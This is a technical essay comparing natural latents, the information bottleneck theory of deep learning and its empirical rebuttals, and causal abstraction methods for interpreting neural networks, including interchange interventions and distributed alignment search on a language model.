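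This is a much stronger conclusion than translatability, because it fixes the geometry and holds for every pair of layers. But the result depends on the learning procedure. Networks that reach an unaligned solution predict just as well, and the natural latent theorems would apply equally to them. If real networks resemble each other for this reason, the resemblance isn't evidence that a brain, which learns differently, would have the same representation. The proof covers only linear networks and doesn't involve mediation or redundancy.

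Work from 2026 on how concepts become directions in a network leads to a similar caution. Many researchers assume that a network encodes a concept as one consistent direction in its activations, so that the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman". Theorists have solved exactly for how such directions align during training in a minimal linear network. Their final alignment depends jointly on the structure of the data and the task. Deeper networks align them better, and the size of the initial weights limits how well they can align. In nonlinear networks, the alignment is weaker after a layer's nonlinear step than before it, and the theorists found signs of the same effect in current image and language models. These results concern how consistently a network encodes a concept that its task already requires. A poorly aligned network may contain the same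 latent in a form that is harder to read.

### Redundancy among neurons

One line of work comes close to the two conditions, although its observables are groups of neurons and not parts of the world. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained very wide image classifiers, kept a random chunk of the neurons in the last hidden layer and set the others to zero. Above a critical size, a chunk performed about as well as a complete network of that width, and a linear formula could reconstruct the entire layer from it with an R² (the share of the variance explained) close to 1.

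The proposed explanation is that a wide layer consists of groups of neurons that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. If so, the shared information is an approximate natural latent over the groups. The experiments don't give the errors in bits, and these errors could be appreciable. As with the bias of a coin, the stochastic redundancy error would be about half a bit per dimension of the signal, or about five bits for two halves of a layer with a ten-dimensional signal. R² can also be near 1 even when features that vary little are lost.

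The translatability theorem's hardest premise is easy to satisfy for this kind of latent. Two researchers can run the same network on the same inputs as often as they like, so they can agree as closely as they wish on the probabilities of its activations. Any account of the layer that explains all the dependence between two groups of neurons must then include the shared signal, however the researcher describes it. Finding out whether that signal corresponds to an animal, a texture or an accident of the training images takes data from outside the network.

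## What became of the information bottleneck theory of deep learning?

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning is the closest earlier attempt to explain learned representations with information theory. Both it and the theory of natural latents concern the smallest summary that still serves its purpose. In the information bottleneck theory, that purpose is to predict a target chosen in advance.

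### Keep what predicts the target

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) addressed a gap in the theory of lossy compression. A transcript of a speech contains far fewer bits than the recording, so one can discard most of the recording without losing any words. But in the standard theory, the user has to specify that the words matter by supplying a measure of how bad each kind of distortion is, which amounts to choosing which features to keep. Tishby and colleagues replaced this measure with a second variable, Y, that determines what is relevant. If Y is the transcript, a good summary of the recording keeps the words, and if Y is the speaker's identity, it keeps the voice.

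Let X be the signal and T a summary computed from X, possibly with some randomness. The method chooses T to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term counts the bits the summary keeps about the signal, and the second counts the bits it gives about the target. The parameter β sets the weight of each bit about the target. At β = 0 every signal gets the same summary, and a larger β allows more detail. T can't contain more information about Y than about X, so keeping nothing is optimal for any β up to 1. In the first block table, with X1 as the signal and X2 as the target, the block label is the best summary for every β above 1.

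The best summary satisfies

P(t|x) = (P(t)/Z) exp(−β D(P(Y|x)‖P(Y|t))),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Signals therefore tend to go to the summary values that imply similar probabilities for Y. Tishby and colleagues did not choose the Kullback–Leibler divergence as their measure of distortion. It follows from the objective. The equation has P(Y|t) on the right, which itself depends on the assignment, so in practice one alternates between updating the two.

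As β grows without limit, the best summary becomes the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y. In most real data, no two values of X give exactly the same distribution over Y, so this statistic merges almost none of them. A finite β gives an approximate version that is smaller than X.

### Fitting and compression

In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that the layers of a deep network approach this trade-off during training, with the input as X and the correct label as Y. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a network small enough to measure. Its input was 12 binary digits, so there were 4,096 possible inputs. The label depended only on which of 64 groups the input belonged to, so at most 6 of the input's 12 bits of information were relevant.

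The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each hidden unit applied the tanh function, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. They trained 50 networks from different random starts and plotted each layer's I(X;T) against its I(T;Y) during training.

All 50 networks followed similar paths. In what Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label for a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). In the compression phase, the layers lost information about the input over thousands of further epochs. This phase began at roughly epoch 350, when the average adjustment to the weights became smaller than its random variation between batches of data. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that the weights then change almost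 at random, that this erases irrelevant detail, and that the compression is "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". The trained layers lay close to the theoretical optimum.

One of their own experiments should have made people cautious. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label, which made those networks worse. They also said their account would explain the success of deep learning only "if our findings hold for general networks and tasks".

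### The activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code, then switched the activation function from tanh to ReLU. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and it was far more common in practice. With ReLU, the hidden layers' information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase, and the networks still generalised well. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU. This rebuttal was first presented in 2018.

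A single unit is enough to explain it. Suppose a tanh unit receives a normally distributed number multiplied by a weight. If the weight is 0.01, every output falls into one of the two middle bins, and the bin gives 1 bit of information about the input. If the weight is 1, the outputs spread over all 30 bins, and the bin gives about 4.9 bits. If the weight is 100, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, and the information drops to about 1.15 bits. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows.

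Saxe and colleagues found no support for the other claims either:

- Tanh networks compressed just as much when every step used all the training data, which removes the randomness that supposedly caused compression.
- Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and overfitted at the same time, while some linear networks generalised well without compressing.
- The theoretical argument confused two kinds of uncertainty. Random wandering makes the weights vary from one training run to the next, but this doesn't make the input more uncertain to someone who knows the activations in one particular run.

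They did find a limited kind of compression. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while its total information about the input kept rising. This happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. Later evidence is mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Gabrié and colleagues in which ReLU networks did compress on a task with relevant and irrelevant information.

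### Infinite information

A tanh unit loses no information when its weight is large, because tanh is one-to-one and the exact output still determines the input. Only binning the output loses information. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that if the inputs vary continuously and the activation function never goes flat, as with tanh, then I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. ReLU does go flat, so with it I(X;T) can be finite.

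If the inputs come from a finite list, the true value of I(X;T) is finite but equally uninformative. Almost every tanh network gives different inputs different activations, so for 4,096 equally likely inputs I(X;T) is 12 bits in every layer, before and after training. The objective is therefore useless for training such a network directly, because it is either infinite or flat almost everywhere and so provides no slope to follow.

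Amjad and Geiger also objected that mutual information doesn't depend on how information is encoded. A layer that puts cats and dogs in two well-separated clusters scores the same as one that mixes them intricately, although only the first is robust to small disturbances and easy for the next layer to use. The 2023 reviewers raised the same objection to Wentworth's theory.

### Adding noise

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the quantity meaningful by adding a little noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement. Small amounts of noise hardly changed the networks. A classifier of handwritten digits made about 50 validation errors without noise and about 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

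They built an estimator with a proven error bound. In one typical case the bound required four billion samples, but they used four million after checking that more made no difference. The number of samples actually needed for a good estimate also grows exponentially with the number of units, which limits the method to small layers.

In the noisy version of the 2017 network, information about the input did fall late in training, because the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together until the noise made them indistinguishable. For example, if four equally likely inputs produce four distinct outputs, the outputs carry 2 bits. If training pushes three of them together until they are indistinguishable, only 0.81 bits remain. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights so that the units did not saturate, the clustering and the compression disappeared, and test accuracy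 was 98% instead of 97%. They also showed that the binned quantity from 2017 tracks the same clustering. The original plots therefore measured the geometry of the activations rather than a loss of information.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, surveyed 20 studies and similarly concluded that the compression in their plots was mostly geometric, and that the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation was more convincing than the evidence for it. One of the 20 was a later study by Schwartz-Ziv himself, with Alemi, which found no compression and disputed the link. Better measurement hasn't supported the original picture either. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase in a noisy network, and the number of phases seemed to vary from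 layer to layer. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose activations take only two values, which keeps the information finite, and calls many of the earlier analyses unreliable.

Another response has been to replace I(X;T) with a different quantity. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, use a term based on synergy, the information that input features give only in combination, as in XOR. Their version shows compression for five activation functions, whereas the standard one shows it only for tanh. But they still estimate the new term with bins, and a fall in it doesn't confirm the original theory's claim about I(X;T).

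### What survived

The claim that compression can help generalisation has survived in a weaker form. Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that the gap between training and test error is small whenever I(X;T) is small compared with the logarithm of the number of training examples. The conjecture fails if the network learns its representation from the same examples. For instance, a network that classifies images as cats or dogs could memorise the labels of its training images and answer "dog" for every other image. A layer that stores only this answer has at most one bit of information about the image, even though the network has learned nothing that generalises.

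Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, added the missing term. With n training examples, their bound on the gap is roughly

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S))/n],

where φ is the learned function that turns inputs into representations and S is the training set. The first term is what the layer keeps about the input beyond the label. The second is what the function itself has absorbed from the training set, which is large for the memorising network. They describe compression as one way to control the gap, but "not the only or necessary way".

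Across 540 image classifiers, the gap had a correlation of 0.85 with an estimate of the combined quantity and 0.72 with the smallest I(X;T) of any layer. By rank correlation, the combined quantity has little advantage, scoring 0.86 against 0.85 for I(X;T) averaged over layers. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) also disputes the proof, arguing that the bound depends on the entropies of the representation and the weights, not on the two mutual informations, and that the claimed rate doesn't follow.

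The bottleneck has done better as a method than as an explanation. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) trained networks that map each input to a probability distribution instead of a single point. This keeps the information the representation carries about the input finite, and they could optimise a computable bound on the objective. Sampling from the distribution adds noise, which tends to obscure small, idiosyncratic changes to an image. Amjad and Geiger credited the success of such methods to the added noise and the replacement objectives, not to the bottleneck principle. The method is still in use. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) applies a conditional version to the reasoning of language models, scoring a summary by the information it adds about Y when X is already known.

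### Compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, revived the claim of two phases at a much larger scale. They studied OLMo2, a family of language models with published checkpoints from different stages of training. They took the current token (a word or piece of a word) as X, the next one as Y, and the model's activations as T. Further tests used sequences of two to four tokens. To estimate entropy, they kept only each activation's direction, compared it with a set of random reference directions, and measured how evenly the activations spread over them.

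The 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about the next token and then, as its prediction error levelled off, slowly lost information about the input. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but never compressed the input much.

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. The ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the models' average score on six benchmarks. The correlation was −0.38 for information about the current token alone and only 0.08 for information about the next. The best predictor was how well the activations distinguished responses that people preferred from those they rejected (0.76), rather than compression.

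These correlations are useful for comparing models, but they don't show that compression improves performance. Conklin and colleagues say their figures aren't the true entropies. Their method measures how activations cluster by direction, much as the bins did in 2017. The bound they use is also doubtful here. They treat a model as optimal when I(T;Y) equals I(X;T), because a summary of X can't reveal more about Y than it does about X. But a language model's activations depend on all the preceding text, not just the last few tokens, so they can contain information about the next token that X lacks.

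Activations can also cluster while retaining most of the information in the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work that finds very rich information even in the late layers of language models. It notes that residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, tend to prevent compression.

### How close is the bottleneck to a natural latent?

The two theories are closer than their histories suggest. Let the signal be X1 and the target X2. Since T is computed from X1 alone, two applications of the chain rule give

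I(X1;T) − β I(T;X2) = I(T;X1|X2) + (β − 1) I(X1;X2|T) − (β − 1) I(X1;X2).

The last term doesn't depend on T. The first two are a stochastic redundancy error and the mediation error, so for any β above 1 the bottleneck minimises a weighted sum of natural latent errors. The other redundancy error, I(T;X2|X1), is zero because T is computed from X1. At β = 2 the bottleneck finds the latent with the smallest total stochastic error among those computed from X1. For the leaky table, this latent is the block of X1, mislabelled about one time in 8,000. The noise lowers the total error by about 0.0002 bits.

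The bottleneck and the natural latent differ when the target isn't another part of the world. In the block table, suppose the target is whether X1 is odd. The bottleneck keeps that bit and discards the block label, but the natural latent over X1 and X2 is still the block label, regardless of the target. Using the bottleneck therefore requires choosing a target, while using a natural latent requires choosing a split into observables. Either choice can determine the answer, and neither theory includes a method for making it.

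The information bottleneck theory also made claims about what training does. The natural latent theorems make none, so experiments like those of Saxe and colleagues can't refute them. But the argument that minds share concepts does depend on such a claim, that limited memory pushes a mind towards the smallest mediator. This is close to the compression hypothesis, and the evidence for that hypothesis is discouraging. Many networks keep far more information about their input than their task requires and still generalise well. Such a network may contain a natural latent along with nearly all the other information in its input.

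The problem of infinite information also affects the translatability theorem. Suppose Bob is a tanh network that reads X1 to predict X2. For almost all weights, each layer is in effect a copy of X1, so it mediates exactly between X1 and X2, and it determines Alice's latent if that latent is natural. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for Bob before training, so confirming it would reveal nothing about the effect of training.

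A test that can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one therefore needs noise. The noise should be part of the network's own operation, as it was for Goldfeld and colleagues, because an arbitrary choice of bins can create or hide a trend. A layer then mediates only if the information that X1 gives about X2 survives the noise. Researchers who report natural latent errors for a network's activations should give them at several noise levels and for more than one activation function, alongside the same errors for a network with random weights.

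## How does causal abstraction compare as a foundation?

Researchers can observe a trained network's activations, and they can also change them to see how this affects the output. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a system correctly predicts the effects of such changes. Researchers have used it to test hypotheses about a language model with seven billion parameters, but nobody appears to have published natural latent errors for a trained network of any size.

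### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Background variables, whose values come from outside the model, supply any randomness. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

The two models of Alice's coin show why this matters, because they make the same predictions about observed flips but different predictions about an intervention. In both, someone who sees the first flip land heads should give the second flip an 82% chance of heads. Suppose instead that someone places the coin heads up rather than flipping it the first time. In Alice's model, the type of coin produces both flips, so the second still has a 50% chance of heads. In Bob's model, if we read it causally, the first result produces the second, so the second has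 an 82% chance of heads.

If a detailed model and a simple one describe the same system, they should agree about interventions. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this into a definition. Let τ translate each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level one, and let ω translate each allowed low-level intervention i into a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every allowed i,

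τ[P_low(do i)] = P_high(do ω(i)).

To get the left side, we intervene on the detailed model and translate the resulting distribution upward, while to get the right side, we translate the intervention upward and apply it to the simple model.

Total cholesterol fails this test. One diet raises it by raising LDL, which increases the risk of heart disease, and another by raising HDL, which reduces the risk. Both diets translate into the same high-level intervention, "raise total cholesterol", but they have opposite effects, so early trials of such diets gave conflicting results.

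Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) showed that the definition is too permissive. Suppose the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and each of two models is certain to be in one particular state. Then a function that sends every state of one model to the certain state of the other satisfies the equation. Such a function exists in each direction, even if the models are unrelated. Beckers and Halpern therefore required the match to hold for every probability distribution, derived ω from τ, and required τ to reach every high-level state.

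Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, also sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and ignores any leftovers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without such groups, two models can agree under intervention while leaving open which part of the low-level system corresponds to each high-level variable.

Energy shows how strict this is. An object's velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy, but both energies depend on the mass, so setting the mass alone doesn't correspond to a definite change in the energies. The two energies still form an abstraction in a weaker sense if we only allow interventions that set all three low-level variables together.

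### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the constructive definition to neural networks. (Atticus Geiger is not the Geiger who surveyed the information bottleneck studies.) Its introductory example is a network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores S in a particular group of units, L, and then computes S + z.

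An interchange intervention tests this. We run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L. Then we run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at L with the recorded ones. In the high-level model, the same swap sets S to 9, so the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If L holds x + y and the rest of the network uses it as that sum, the network will also output 12.

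One swap is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a network that adds y and z first and stores that sum at L would also output 1 + 11 = 12 for this pair. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the hypothesis still predicts 12, but this network outputs 1 + 14 = 15.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the fraction of all pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the high-level model agree after the swap. Three digits give a million such pairs. A network that stores x + y at L scores 100%. One that stores y + z agrees only when x and z change by the same amount from one input to the other, so it scores 6.7%.

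*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a later and more general framework, in which interventions can edit a variable's equation instead of replacing it with a constant. This matters for networks, where several concepts may share the same units. The framework treats many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, as special cases of causal abstraction. It doesn't use probabilities, because a trained network's computation is deterministic.

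### Finding the directions

Networks rarely keep one variable in one set of units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8.

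Suppose we use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's first hidden unit with the source's. The corresponding swap gives the high-level model two true inputs, so it outputs "true". The network's hidden units are now 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to only 1.54, so it outputs "false". If we first rotate the hidden units back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p. Swapping that coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

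Distributed alignment search finds the rotation automatically:

1. The researcher writes down a high-level model and picks a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the high-level model supplies the output that should follow a swap.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network gives those outputs when the chosen dimensions are swapped. The network's own weights stay fixed.

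Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that computes (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when both pairs of objects match or neither does. With a high-level model that computes the two equalities first, the search reached 100%, while alignments that used whole units reached at most 73%.

A second experiment showed that a perfect score can be misleading. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, a variable for "this word implies that word" also scored 100%. But a further search split the variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The network had stored the two words side by side at that point, and the swap worked because it moved both.

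### Prices and a language model

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the search so that it also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and ran it on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They asked Alpaca whether a given amount fell within a given price range, and it answered 85% of these questions correctly.

They compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best score at any layer and token position, along with the approximate score for a random rotation:

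| What the high-level model works out first | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself, as a single item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Suppose the base prompt has a range of $1.30 to $8.55 and an amount of $3.50, and the source prompt has an amount below its own lower limit. Swapping in the source's answer to "is it above the lower limit?" should change Alpaca's reply from yes to no, and it usually did.

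The first two hypotheses are compatible, since the first is the second with one variable left out. The alignment for the lower limit carried over to a price range not used in the search (0.95). The alignment for both limits carried over to prompts that began with irrelevant text and to prompts that asked for "True" or "False" (0.83 each). In successful cases, each variable took up only 5–10% of the representation.

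Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. Some positions scored up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but the score fell to zero in every robustness check. This is good evidence that the search found something Alpaca had learned, but weaker evidence that Alpaca has no other variables that would score as well, because the search tested only the four hypotheses people had thought of.

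### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation, which is a restrictive kind of map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any one-to-one function, then under mild assumptions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it.

The adding network shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer encodes x, y and z, and the network never computes x + y as an intermediate step. An unrestricted map can relabel the activation for each input as a pair made up of x + y and a serial number for that input. If the sum from (4, 5, 6) is swapped into the run on (1, 2, 3), the result is 9 paired with the serial number of (1, 2, 3). No real input produces that pair, so the map can translate it back into any activation that makes the network output 12. The swap then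 has the effect that the hypothesis predicts, even though only the map computes x + y.

This trick needs the theorem's main assumptions. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct, so that a serial number exists, and must have activations that produce each possible answer. The inputs must also be countable, and the network must have enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order. The assumption that inputs stay distinct also made the information bottleneck's I(X;T) uninformative.

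The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also matched networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a sentence-completion task in which a model must name the person who receives something. The algorithm has one variable, the order of the two names. With flexible maps, the algorithm aligned almost perfectly with randomly initialised language models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. Scores for linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

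So a researcher needs to restrict the map, usually by assuming that networks encode concepts as straight directions. The curves Goodfire found for months and rhymes suggest that some concepts don't fit this assumption. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and suggest choosing case by case.

Testing on unseen data is a partial defence. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees only that a matching map exists, and a map that has to memorise a serial number for every input does not work on new inputs. Wu and colleagues' robustness checks rely on the same weakness.

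### More than one explanation

Restricting the map doesn't make the explanation unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many algorithms can align with the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a statistical problem in which the evidence doesn't determine the answer, and gives a case where intervening on single components does. It also calls causal abstraction promising, because several low-level mechanisms with the same effect can merge into one high-level variable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends accepting a class of equivalent explanations instead of expecting a single true one.

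The latest objection concerns the linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with a unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything later in the model. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map that combines the two makes gender appear to control the verb, because swapping the combined feature carries the gender signal into the verb's direction.

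A similar trick gets a perfect score in the adding network. Suppose the last layer holds the total t, which the network outputs, and an unused unit d that equals x + y. We can describe the layer by d and t − d, a linear change of coordinates. With the earlier inputs, the swap replaces d with 9 and keeps t − d = 3, so t becomes 12. This works for all numbers, so testing on unseen numbers would not expose the trick, even though the network may have computed the total by adding y and z first. Changing d while holding t fixed would expose it, because the output would stay the same.

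Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in language models trained on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and uses the Alpaca study as an example.

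Defenders have answered part of this. Makelov and colleagues had shown that a swap can succeed by using directions that normally have no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues replied that this isn't in itself a fault. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to control a network, since the swap does change the output as intended, but less convincing if the aim is to learn how the network normally reaches its answer. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Thomas Icard and his co-authors defend the framework mainly as a means of control. They say that it already picks out variables for controlling a system in terms people understand, and that dividing a system into meaningful parts remains a central problem.

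### Two different questions about a variable

Natural latents depend only on the distribution of the observables. The block label is an exact natural latent whether X1 causes X2 or some third thing causes both. Alice can therefore use the theorems to translate a concept, but not to predict what would happen if she or Bob changed anything. Wentworth's 2020 definition of abstraction had a causal version, but the 2023 conditions for natural latents do not.

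A variable can pass causal abstraction's test and still be a poor natural latent. In an adding network that works in the hypothesised way, S = x + y gets an interchange score of 100%. If the pair (x, y) is one observable and the total is the other, with all digits equally likely, then S mediates between them exactly and the pair determines S. But the total leaves 3.0 bits of uncertainty about S, while a constant latent has an error of only 1.03 bits, the mutual information of the two observables. So S is a worse natural latent than a constant. S would be a good natural latent over two groups of units that each stored a copy of x + y.

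Conversely, suppose every large group of units in a layer of an image classifier reveals how brightly lit the photograph is. Brightness may then be part of a good natural latent over those groups, but an interchange intervention on it would not change the label if the classifier doesn't use brightness to choose one.

The theories also require different inputs from the researcher. In causal abstraction, the researcher supplies a high-level model and searches for it in the network, so a failed search may mean only that nobody thought of the right model. With natural latents, the researcher supplies the observables, and their distribution fixes the latent up to relabelling and error. Choosing observables usually commits the researcher to much less than specifying a complete algorithm does.

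Unrestricted maps are less of a problem for natural latents than for causal abstraction. Relabelling a variable doesn't change how many bits it shares with another, so no encoding can turn a variable that fails mediation or redundancy into one that passes. Unrestricted maps are still a problem for deciding whether a network represents a latent, because even a layer with random weights can contain every natural latent over its input. Both theories need a limit on how hard it can be to read a variable out of a network, and neither has one.

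In causal abstraction, a high interchange score applies only to the network, algorithm and inputs tested. A researcher can carry a variable between two networks that match the same algorithm, but only after testing both. With natural latents, the translatability theorem lets Alice check her own latent and draw a conclusion about agents she has never met, provided they predict the same things.

Partial success is also easier to handle with natural latents, because the proofs carry approximation errors through to the conclusions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists as a drawback that causal abstraction's equivalence is all-or-nothing, even when an explanation is incomplete. Interchange accuracy provides a graded score, but a score of 0.86 doesn't bound how much of one agent's concept another agent lacks.

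### What each could take from the other

Natural latents would need conditions that hold under interventions. A structural causal model gives one distribution for each intervention, so one could require a single latent, defined by a fixed rule, to be natural in all of them. This resembles Wentworth and Lorell's test on mixtures, with interventions in place of an agent's hypotheses. Factored space models partly connect natural latents to causal abstraction, because their notion of independence still holds when the probabilities change.

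The theory would need a list of allowed interventions, as Rubenstein and colleagues' theory does, and the list would affect which concepts count as natural. If someone heats one of two distant chunks of gas, the chunks no longer have the same temperature, and redundancy fails until the heat spreads. Heating the whole container does not cause this problem.

Causal abstraction could use natural latents as a source of hypotheses. A researcher could split a wide layer into two groups of units, extract the signal that both groups contain, and simultaneously replace it in both groups with its value from another input. If the output changed systematically, the network would be using a variable that nobody had to guess beforehand. The researcher still wouldn't know what the variable means or which equations connect it to other variables, which a high-level causal model also requires.
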